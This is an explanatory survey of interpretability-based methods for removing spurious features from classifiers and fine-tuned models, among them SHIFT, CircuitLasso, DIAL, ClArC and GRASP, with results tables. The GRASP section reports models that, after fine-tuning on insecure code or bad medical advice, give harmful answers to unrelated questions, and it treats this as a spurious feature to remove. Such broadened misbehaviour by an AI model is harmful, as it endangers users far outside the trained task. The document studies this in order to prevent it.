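The λ term pushes most activations to zero, so only a few features represent each input. Training needs text but no labels, and nobody chooses the concepts in advance. People work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with two small language models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They trained the Pythia SAEs on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 64 times as many features as neurons at each location, and used published SAEs with 16,384 features each for Gemma. They then asked machine learning researchers to rate, from 0 to 100, how interpretable the most influential features and neurons in the Pythia biography classifier were. The influential SAE features averaged 81.5, well above the 52.8 for randomly chosen features. The influential neurons averaged 36.0, compared with 32.6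 for randomly chosen neurons.

Explaining a behavior also takes fewer SAE features than neurons. On a grammar task, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favors features, because each error term is an entire vector.

The error also limits what a person can remove, because ablating a feature subtracts f_i(x)v_i from the activations and leaves the error, ε(x), in place. A person therefore can't inspect or remove any gender information in the error. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues estimated that the error made up 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations.

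### Estimating each feature's effect

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT. It starts with a trained classifier and looks for the SAE features that most affect its loss on its own training data. For an input x, let m be the loss −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. The effect of ablating feature i is

E_i = m(x with f_i set to 0) − m(x)

Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, and there are hundreds of thousands of them. A cheaper estimate, called attribution patching, uses the gradient:

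E_i ≈ −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i

A single backward pass gives this value for all features. But it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the feature shrinks to zero, and Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated some effects in the early layers. They therefore averaged the gradient over N = 10 points between zero and the feature's actual value:

E_i ≈ −f_i · (1/N) Σ_α ∂m/∂f_i, evaluated at αf_i for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

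This is a version of integrated gradients, applied to internal features instead of pixels.

Suppose a classifier reads the two neurons from the earlier example and computes z = −(neuron 1) + 3·(neuron 2) − 1.4, where a positive score means "nurse" and a negative one "professor". In terms of the two concepts, this is

z = 1.8g + n − 1.4

For a female nurse with g = n = 1, the score is 1.4 and the probability of "nurse" is 0.80. The effects of ablating each feature are then:

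| Feature | One gradient | Average of ten gradients | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female language | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Nursing | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The single gradient gives only about half the true effect of female language, because the loss rises faster as the score falls. Both effects are positive, so removing either feature makes the classifier do worse on this training example. We can't tell from these numbers that one feature is spurious and the other is not.

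A feature can be active at many words in a text, so SHIFT adds up its effects over all the words and averages these sums over the training examples. It keeps the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value, which leaves a list short enough for a person to read.

### Verdicts, ablation and retraining

For each feature on the list, Marks and colleagues looked at the excerpts that activated it most strongly, drawn from a large general text collection, and at the words it made the language model more likely to predict. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". Many of the features in the Pythia classifier detected gendered pronouns or names.

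They then set the rejected features to zero and retrained the classifier's final layer on the same training data. The two-neuron example shows why retraining can be necessary. A positive score still means "nurse":

| Biography | Original score | Female language ablated | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Male nurse | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Female professor | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
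| Male professor | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.5 |

The original classifier labels all women nurses and all men professors. After the ablation, gender has no effect on the score, but the classifier labels everyone a professor. This is because its cutoff is still halfway between the original scores of a female nurse and a male professor, and nursing vocabulary alone isn't enough to reach it. In this example, that happens whenever gender had more than half of the total weight. Retraining only needs to change the offset from −1.4 to −0.5. A training set of only female nurses and male professors is enough, because the final layer no longer receives gender information.

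If the ablation had missed some gender information, retraining on such data could also teach the classifier to use that information again. Accuracy after retraining is therefore a stricter test of the removal than accuracy before retraining.

### The biography experiment

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. Their ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender always predicted profession. The balanced set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

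Each classifier averaged a language model's activations over all the words in a biography and applied logistic regression to the average. The attribution step produced 67 features for Pythia, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and 46 for Gemma, of which they judged 43 irrelevant.

The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the prediction matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. A value of 50% means the predictions are unrelated to gender.

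| Method | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 |
| Random features ablated | 24.4 | 18.0 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 76.0 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
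| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| Feature skyline | 62.9 | 56.7 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 41.5 | 5.6 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Oracle | 91.9 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

The oracle is a classifier trained directly on the balanced set, where gender doesn't help. On Gemma, ablation alone left worst-group accuracy at 50.0%, and retraining raised it to 92.9%, almost the same as the oracle's 93.1%. The gender column stayed close to 50% throughout, so this test detected no return of the reliance on gender after retraining on the ambiguous set.

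Marks and colleagues say Gemma scored low after ablation because the ablation damaged the model's performance. Because the four groups are equally large, the three Gemma figures in that row imply that accuracy was 50% on either male nurses or female professors and about 99% on the other group. A shifted cutoff, as in the two-neuron example, would produce this imbalance, and retraining would easily correct it.

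Ablating the same number of random SAE features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. The two skylines select the features or neurons most responsible for predicting gender on the balanced set, using gender labels that SHIFT doesn't have. Even with this advantage, removing neurons lowered Gemma's worst-group accuracy to 5.6%, since the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession. Without retraining, SHIFT did about as well as the feature skyline.

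The concept bottleneck is a stronger competitor to SHIFT. A person lists 20 words related to the task, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and the classifier receives only the similarity between the biography's activations and each word's. On Gemma, this reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy without a sparse autoencoder. However, someone has to name the core concepts, while SHIFT only requires a person to judge features that the model already uses.

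Two choices affect how to interpret the Gemma experiment. Many layers worked equally well on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick the one whose original classifier generalized worst. This left the most room for improvement, so the starting point of 18.2% isn't typical. They also didn't ablate some features with large effects because they couldn't interpret them. These features were active mainly on the marker that opens each text.

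### Finding the features more cheaply

The attribution step needs gradients from the whole language model, which becomes expensive as models grow. CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaces it with a regression. The language model processes each biography once, and the method stores the SAE activations z from a single layer. It then fits weights a to predict the label y:

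minimize loss(y, a·z) + λ Σ_i |a_i|

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. A person inspects the features with the largest weights and zeroes those related to gender. Retraining the classifier afterwards is optional, as in SHIFT.

Finding the features took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, it took 107.4 seconds, compared with 908.4 for SHIFT. These times exclude the manual inspection that both methods need, so the saving for a whole project is smaller.

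Worst-group accuracy was about the same for the two methods:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, ablation only | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
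| Oracle | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

Both Gemma models again needed retraining after the ablation. On the largest model, the concept bottleneck matched the best result, so inspecting SAE features had no advantage over a list of 20 words. The task may be too easy at that model size to reveal differences between the methods.

A regression of this kind can also overlook features. If two gender features are always active together, the penalty depends only on the sum of their weights, and the fit may give all the weight to one of them. The other then has a weight of zero, so the person inspecting the list never sees it. A retrained classifier could still use that feature, although the gender accuracies of 50.5% to 52.8% after retraining give little sign that it did.

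### Letting a program choose

A person who has to read dozens of features for every classifier soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT so that they could use it to compare sparse autoencoders. When the classifier reads the autoencoder's output directly, the attribution formula becomes very simple. For classifier weights w, the score of feature i is

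(v_i · w) × (average f_i in one class − average f_i in the other)

In the ambiguous set of the two-neuron example, both concepts are present for nurses and absent for professors, so female language scores 1.8 and nursing scores 1.0. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reads the texts that activate the highest-scoring features, and the procedure ablates the features that Claude rates as unrelated to profession.

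The language model agreed only moderately with people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, after the researchers adjusted its instructions using 60 examples they labeled by hand. Its most common mistake was to rate a feature as unrelated to a concept when it was related, which can lead this procedure to remove a core feature.

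The other selection method avoids the judge by training a second classifier to predict gender and ablating the features that matter most to that classifier. If gender and profession are independent in the second classifier's data, a nursing feature is equally active for men and women on average, so its score is zero. This works well, but it requires gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to avoid. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the test into a standard benchmark and also selects features this way, partly because a language model judge is costly and may be biased.

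To compare results, Karvonen and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement the ablation achieves:

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

Applying this to the profession accuracies from the biography experiment gives 0.86 for SHIFT on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma, both without retraining. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a single sparse autoencoder of a newer type can be enough, whereas the original experiment used sparse autoencoders throughout the model.

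Removing features can help only if spurious features are the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined small classifiers that used a few SAE features and did poorly on data that differed from their training set. The language model o1 ranked the features by how likely they were to be spurious, and the researchers removed the top-ranked ones. They concluded that spurious features weren't the main reason for the failures, and turned to another explanation, that the SAE features don't work reliably on the new data.

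### Removing features from image embeddings

Similar methods exist for models like CLIP, which map images and text to vectors in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". There is no training set for the task, so a correction can't rely on retraining a final layer. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) describes a method for this setting called DIAL.

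In DIAL, a person names the spurious attributes, for example "male" and "female", but doesn't judge individual features. CLIP itself sorts the images by attribute. Each SAE feature's score is the difference in its average activation between the two sets of images, multiplied by the similarity between the feature's direction and the vector for the attribute's name. DIAL selects the features with the largest scores.

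It removes them by projection. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the selected directions, the edited vector is

e − λQQᵀe

where e is the image vector as the autoencoder reconstructs it and λ is between 0 and 1. DIAL applies this only to images that it suspects the spurious feature has affected, such as those far from the center of their predicted class.

Setting a feature's activation to zero removes only that feature's contribution. Projection with λ = 1 removes everything along the feature's direction, including what other features contribute. Projection helped in tests by Yalavarthi and colleagues, probably because it also removed spurious features that had not been selected. But it can damage core features that point in a similar direction. In the two-neuron example, projecting out female language would shrink the nursing vector from length 1 to 0.28, while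 zeroing would leave it unchanged.

A second version, DIAL+, doesn't need the attribute names. It ablates one SAE feature at a time, notes when this changes an image's predicted class, and selects the features that do so most often among the suspicious images. No one judges whether those features are irrelevant. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Data set and model | Unedited model | DIAL | DIAL+ |
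|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces, smaller CLIP | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| Celebrity faces, larger CLIP | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| Waterbirds, larger CLIP | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| ISIC skin images, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

The gains were large on the skin images and on Waterbirds with the larger model. With the smaller model, DIAL+ barely improved results on Waterbirds, and a simpler method that edits only the text vectors reached 60.3%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suspect that "land background" and "water background" cover too many different scenes for a short description to identify the right features.

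*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) takes directions from the weights of CLIP's last four layers instead of using a sparse autoencoder. The 4,096 directions are too many for a person to inspect, so GPT-5-mini rates each one from 1 to 5 on how closely it relates to backgrounds or locations. The method then removes every direction rated 3 or higher.

Human judgments of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features may also be hard to reuse, because retraining an SAE on the same model from different random starting weights produces a different dictionary of features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired features from two such dictionaries in image models by how closely their directions agreed, then compared the effects of removing each one. The effects on the model's output were nearly the same for only 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, layer and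 dictionary size. Someone who switches to a new dictionary would therefore need to retest the old judgments, even where the new features look like close matches.

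## Can an unwanted feature be suppressed while the model trains?

Ablating a feature in a finished model leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so it works well only if the model has already learned a good substitute. In the earlier linear example, a model with weights (0, 2) uses only the spurious feature s. Setting s to zero makes the model's score zero for every input, whereas continued training with a penalty on w_s can move the weight to the core feature c. SHIFT gets part of this benefit by retraining the final layer after ablation, but the layers below it can't adapt.

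### From a marked region to an internal direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) tried both approaches within one framework, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). ClArC represents an artifact, such as a watermark that appears mostly in one class, as a direction in one layer's activations. To find candidate artifacts, software groups similar heatmaps, and a person inspects the unusual groups. Each image then needs a label for whether it contains the artifact. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of images with and without the artifact, and the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the direction v.

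The correction replaces an activation vector a with

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

where z is a reference point. This gives every image the same value along v and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. The projective version, P-ClArC, does this inside the finished model, with z as the average for images without the artifact. It assumes that everything else the model needs is perpendicular to v. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, continues training after adding the artifact to other classes as well, so that it no longer predicts the label.

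Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added a version called RR-ClArC that penalizes the model's sensitivity to the artifact during a short period of further training. For an output f and an artifact direction h, the penalty is

λ (∇_a f · h)²

RR-ClArC applies the input-gradient penalty at an inner layer. If an annotation mask marks a single input value d, the original penalty is the squared dot product of the input gradient and a vector with 1 in position d and 0 elsewhere. RR-ClArC uses the gradient with respect to the layer's activations instead, and replaces that vector with h. The same direction h applies to every image and can represent a feature that has no location, such as brightness. The layers up to the chosen one have to stay frozen, because changing them could make h no longer match the artifact.

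With several classes, Dreyer and colleagues multiply each class output f_k by a factor m_k and penalize the gradient of the sum. They draw each factor at random from −1 and +1 for every image. Averaged over the draws, the products of different classes cancel, leaving

λ Σ_k (∇_a f_k · h)²

This penalty is zero only if no class output is sensitive to h. The original penalty could also be zero when the contributions of different classes cancelled. Setting one factor to 1 and the rest to 0 restricts the correction to one class. A model can then learn to ignore a timestamp when recognizing a tench (a kind of fish) while still using similar features to recognize a digital clock.

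### Finding the right direction

A classifier that detects an artifact doesn't necessarily point along it. Suppose t is 1 when the artifact is present and 0 otherwise, n is unrelated variation, and two neurons compute

neuron 1 = t + n

neuron 2 = n

Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers t exactly, so a classifier would learn the direction (1, −1). But adding the artifact to an image moves the activations along (1, 0). If a model's output is neuron 1 plus neuron 2, it doesn't change along (1, −1), so the model incurs no penalty, even though adding the artifact changes its output by 1.

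Dreyer and colleagues avoid this with

h = Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄)

where the sum runs over images and the bars denote averages. For yes-or-no labels, h is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without the artifact. If n has the same average in both groups, this gives (1, 0). To test such directions, they added artifacts to images and measured the average change in activations. In VGG-16, an image network, the cosine similarity between this change and h was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from classifiers. Heatmaps of the directions had shown no clear difference on the same data.

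They compute h only from the class that contains the artifact, because comparing different classes would mix the artifact with the class itself. Someone therefore has to notice the artifact after the first round of training and label which images of that class contain it. These labels take less work than masks, but they are still group labels for part of the data. They also can't isolate the artifact in a fully ambiguous set, where every image of the class contains it.

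### What the penalty on directions achieved

Dreyer and colleagues used four data sets. They brightened some hand X-rays from one age group, hid a text message in the lowest bits of some melanoma images, and put timestamps on half of the tench photographs in ImageNet. In the celebrity faces, they used a correlation that already existed between visible collars and being blond less often. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact.

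| Method | X-rays: brightness | Skin: hidden message | ImageNet: timestamp | Faces: collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Input gradient penalty | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
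| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

For brightness and timestamps, removing the direction from the finished model worked as well as the penalty, but it ruined accuracy on the faces. In another network, EfficientNet-B0, it lowered accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%. RR-ClArC kept accuracy at 78.7% on those images and reached 75.6% on images with the artifact. When an artifact's direction overlaps with useful ones, further training may allow the network to compensate.

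The input gradient penalty was unlikely to work on the X-rays and skin images, because both the artifacts and the masks covered the whole image. For collars, which a mask can isolate, its result was within the margin of error of RR-ClArC's. However, it added 73% to the training time of VGG-16, compared with about 20% for RR-ClArC.

A-ClArC often left more sensitivity to the artifact. In the version Dreyer and colleagues tested, every training example has the same value along h. If the layers above are linear, the weight along h then adds the same constant to every score, so minimizing the training loss doesn't push that weight to zero.

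RR-ClArC didn't always remove the model's reliance on the artifact either. On the skin images, VGG-16's average sensitivity along h fell by 97%, but adding the hidden message still lowered accuracy by 17 points. The direction h may miss part of the artifact's effect. The model may also still rely on the artifact in a way the penalty doesn't detect, as with the step functions that defeat the input gradient penalty. Anders and colleagues had warned that penalties on explanations are not guaranteed to work.

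### Keeping a classifier's weights away from SAE features

The same idea works with many directions at once. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, trained logistic regression on activations from Mistral-7B, a language model. If U is the set of SAE features judged unintended, they first subtract those features from each activation vector x:

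x₊ = x − Σ_{i in U} f_i(x) v_i

They then choose the classifier weights θ to minimize

cross-entropy(y, θ·x₊) + β Σ_{i in U} |θ·v_i|

The gradient of the classifier's score is θ, so the score's sensitivity along direction v_i is θ·v_i. The regularizer is therefore another gradient penalty, with absolute values in place of squares. Because the classifier is linear, this sensitivity is the same for every input, so if the score is flat along v_i at the training points, it is also flat between them.

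Subtraction may not be enough, because information such as gender can remain in the autoencoder's error term or in another feature. In the two-neuron example from the biographies, a strong penalty makes θ perpendicular to the female-language direction, so the classifier ignores everything along it. Like projection, the penalty also weakens the nursing signal, but training can compensate with larger weights. The penalty must stay soft when U is large, because if the rejected directions span the whole space, only θ = 0 is perpendicular to all of them.

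Wu and colleagues considered penalizing the covariance between each rejected feature and the prediction. This would require estimating each feature's average activation. For a feature that occurs in 1% of texts, it would take about 38,000 examples to estimate the average to within a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. The penalty on θ doesn't require this estimate.

They tested the method on detecting toxic queries to chatbots, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and distinguishing pneumonia from upper respiratory infections in doctor-patient conversations. For the first two tasks, the test data came from different collections than the training data. The table gives F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Spectral regularization is a general method that limits how strongly a classifier responds to small input changes.

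| Training | Toxic queries | Preferred answers | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Spectral regularization | 44.8 | 71.5 | 64.2 |
| Subtraction without the penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Both, without adapting the SAE to the task | 49.5 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Both, with an adapted SAE | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

Subtraction alone hardly helped, so most of the gain came from the penalty. The clearest improvement was on toxic queries. On diagnosis, F1 varied by about six points between runs, too much to show a gain. Wu and colleagues did not report a run that penalized the same number of randomly chosen features, so some of the improvement may come from general regularization, as it did in the visual question answering experiments with random cues.

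Here, people wrote or adapted the guidelines, but GPT-4o-mini judged the features before the classifier was trained. It read the ten text excerpts that activated each feature most and rated the feature's relevance to the task. In the toxicity task, it rejected features for the word "According" and for repairs with Crazy Glue as irrelevant. In the preference task, it rated a feature as relevant because the excerpts mentioned "diverse cultural items", including a mayonnaise, a video game and Tina Turner's autobiography. Those excerpts seem to share little except names and titles, so a person might have rejected the feature. The cutoff is also unclear. In one passage of the paper, every feature not rated "Yes" is rejected, but in another, those rated "Probably" are kept.

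### Reading a direction from the change in weights

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) presents GRASP, a method that searches for the spurious feature without labels. It applies to models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a change ΔW with few independent directions.

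In one of their examples, a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training code reads as if written by someone hiding malicious intent. Writing insecure code is the task, and the malicious persona is the spurious feature. In earlier work, fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material didn't cause the wider misbehavior.

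GRASP assumes that each example's gradient is the sum of a spurious part and a task part, with three further conditions:

- The spurious part always has the form α·u_S·v_Sᵀ. Only its strength α varies between examples, with average ᾱ. The vector v_S is the pattern that the layer reads from its input, and u_S is the pattern it writes to its output.
- The average task part μ is spread roughly evenly over r directions, because the task has many subtopics. The rest of the task part is independent noise of size τ.
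- The spurious part is much stronger than the average task part and the averaged noise. The justification is that the original model didn't expect the persona to accompany the task, so learning the association requires large changes.

A singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of matrices of the form σ·u·vᵀ, ordered by their size σ. If u₁ and v₁ come from the largest one and N is the number of training examples, the theorem guarantees that

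|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

A value of 1 means the method has found the spurious directions exactly. If the spurious part is ten times as strong as the task part and the task covers 25 directions, the bound is 0.96, ignoring noise. If the two parts are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the bound is zero, which is uninformative because the left side can never be negative. More data reduces only the noise term.

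The reported measurements suggest that the guarantee is weak in practice. Let e be the combined size of the noise and the average task part's largest direction, relative to ᾱ, so that the bound is 1 − 2e. Also relative to ᾱ, the first singular value is at least 1 − e and the second is at most e. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the first was on average 2.3 times the second. At a layer with that ratio, e must be at least 0.30, so the largest overlap the theorem can guarantee is 0.39, though the actual overlap may be much higher. The proof also treats ΔW as a sum of fixed gradients, but training recomputes the gradients as the weights change.

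After finding u₁ and v₁, the procedure discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again from the original model. At every step, it removes the part of the gradient g that lies along u₁v₁ᵀ:

g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ

The model can't easily build new reliance along this direction, but it keeps whatever it already used the direction for.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared this with removing the same kind of direction from activations, either during fine-tuning or in the finished model. The medical model was meant to give subtly wrong medical advice without becoming harmful elsewhere. Another model learned from Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned politically right. Language models judged the answers, scoring task performance from 0 to 5.

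| Method | Medical: harmful answers elsewhere | Medical: task score | Finance: right-leaning answers on politics | Finance: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Removal in the finished model | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| Removal from activations during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

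In the medical test, removing the feature from the finished model cut harmful answers slightly more than GRASP did, but it also halved the task score, which GRASP left unchanged. In the finance test, the GRASP model had the best results of the fine-tuned models, though its advice still scored well below the original model's. On insecure code, GRASP reduced harmful answers from 4.0% to zero. After three passes over the data, the GRASP model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

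The procedure can remove a direction even when the theorem's bound guarantees nothing, since every nonzero weight change has a largest direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest checking for a clear gap after the leading singular values and not relying on the theorem if there is none. But a gap shows only that one direction dominates. Fine-tuning a model to answer in French might also produce a dominant direction, and removing it would undo the intended change. They recommend inspecting the leading directions and using knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove them. A person therefore still has to judge the feature between the first and second fine-tuning runs.

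### Adapters for named groups of features

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, let users choose which features to emphasize or suppress each time they run the model. Before training, the researchers define groups such as semantic content, visual appearance and background. Each group g has its own LoRA adapter ΔW_g, and a small network turns a written instruction I into a gate between 0 and 1 for each adapter:

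W′ = W + Σ_g gate_g(I) · ΔW_g

An instruction to ignore a film poster's appearance should lower the gate for the appearance adapter. Training teaches this by using the true label when the instruction emphasizes core features and a substitute label when it emphasizes spurious ones. A frozen vision-language model predicts the substitute labels from restricted information, such as a poster's colors and typography. These labels matched the true ones in 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the data set. The method needs named groups, instructions and substitute labels, but no record of each example's spurious feature.

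Chung and colleagues measured how far the gates moved between instructions to focus on a group and to ignore it. For film genres, the average change was 0.42 for core groups and 0.47 for spurious ones. Training can include a term that rewards the gates for moving as instructed, so this alone says little about reliance. They also measured how much the log probability of the correct label changed with each gate:

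sensitivity_g = average |∂ log p(y) / ∂gate_g|

On the film data, switching from neutral instructions to instructions to focus on core features raised sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.18 for core groups and lowered it from 0.16 to 0.07 for spurious ones. Sensitivity to core gates was 2.47 times that to spurious gates with meaningful groups, but only 1.08 times with random ones.

Even when a low sensitivity shows that the prediction depends little on an adapter, the prediction may still depend on the feature named in the adapter's label. For example, a poster's colors can affect the prediction through the original weights W, which have no gate. The colors can also affect it through the semantic adapter, because the design doesn't restrict each adapter to its own kind of information.

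The model also wrote image captions that followed the instructions, mentioning clothing and colors when told to focus on appearance, and activities when told to focus on meaning. But a caption that omits color doesn't show that the model ignored color. Chung and colleagues tested this more directly by removing spurious features and checking whether predictions changed. FiLoRA's predictions changed less often than those of models trained with ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning, or models controlled only through prompts.

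## Does ablation remove the reliance or leave it in another form?

Ablation guarantees only that later computation can't use the ablated feature. The classifier may still depend on gender if the same information reaches it through another SAE feature or through the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It may also depend on something correlated with gender, such as a hobby. Researchers can't detect this reliance from the list of ablated features, so they have to look for it in the model's predictions.

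### Testing for what remains

On a balanced set, a classifier that ignores gender should label women as nurses about as often as men in the same profession. If the four combinations of gender and profession are equally common and a classifier's predictions match gender in a fraction G of cases, the rate for women minus the rate for men is 2G − 1, averaged over the two professions. The table applies this formula to the gender accuracies that Marks and colleagues published for the SHIFT experiment and gives the differences in percentage points.

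| Classifier | Pythia | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.8 | 63.8 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Trained on the balanced set | −1.2 | 1.2 |

By this measure, SHIFT removed nearly all the reliance on gender. The remaining four or five points could come from leftover reliance or from some differences in how male and female nurses write their biographies.

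An average difference near zero between women and men can hide opposite effects. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of female nurses and 85% of male nurses as nurses, but also 5% of female professors and 15% of male professors. The average difference is zero and the accuracy is 90%, yet the classifier is wrong three times as often about men as about women. Comparing the four groups would reveal this.

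Accuracy also doesn't reflect influence that is too weak to change an answer. A model might compute 1·c + 1.8·s, where the core feature c and the spurious feature s are each −1 or +1. It follows s and gets 50% of a balanced set right. If an ablation halves the weight on s to 0.9, accuracy rises to 100%, although s still has 47% of the total weight. s would decide the answer again on an input where the core evidence is half as strong.

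Researchers can detect such influence by editing the input. For example, they can change "she" to "he" throughout a biography, leave everything else alone, and measure how much the classifier's score changes. But this tests only the words they thought to change. A classifier that ignores pronouns may still respond to first names. Some edits also produce text unlike anything in the training data, such as a man described as "née Smith", which may itself change the score.

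Further training on the ambiguous set tests whether the classifier can pick up gender again. Suppose an ablation leaves a fraction r of the gender signal, in a direction perpendicular to the profession signal, and leaves the profession signal at full strength. Because the two signals always agree in training, the data determine only their combined contribution to the score, and weight decay favors the smallest weights that produce it. Gender then supplies r²/(1 + r²) of the total, which is 8% when 30% of the signal is left and 20% when half is left. A retrained classifier can therefore do well on a balanced set even when much of the gender information is still available to it.

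Retraining the whole language model would be too strict a test. The pronouns are still in the text, so the lower layers could build a new gender feature from them, however thorough the original ablation was.

### How hard was the biography task?

A later reanalysis of the Pythia experiment tested which of the 55 ablated features were responsible for the improvement. Ten came from the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector before the model combines it with its neighbors. These features can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she" or "Mrs". The reanalysis ablated these ten and the other 45 separately, without retraining the classifier. It also trained an ordinary classifier on the ambiguous set after deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies.

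| Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 features | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted, no SAE | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The ten embedding features produced most of the gain, and deleting words did as well as the full SHIFT procedure. Karvonen and colleagues had found the same pattern, reaching 86% accuracy by ablating only embedding features and 88% by ablating features throughout the model.

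The comparison with word deletion is complicated because the 93.7% comes from a classifier that read the activations of layer 1, whereas the SHIFT classifier read layer 4. Deleting the words gave only 86.5% at layer 4. However, the task hardly needs a language model. With a different model, a classifier that read only the token embeddings reached 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted.

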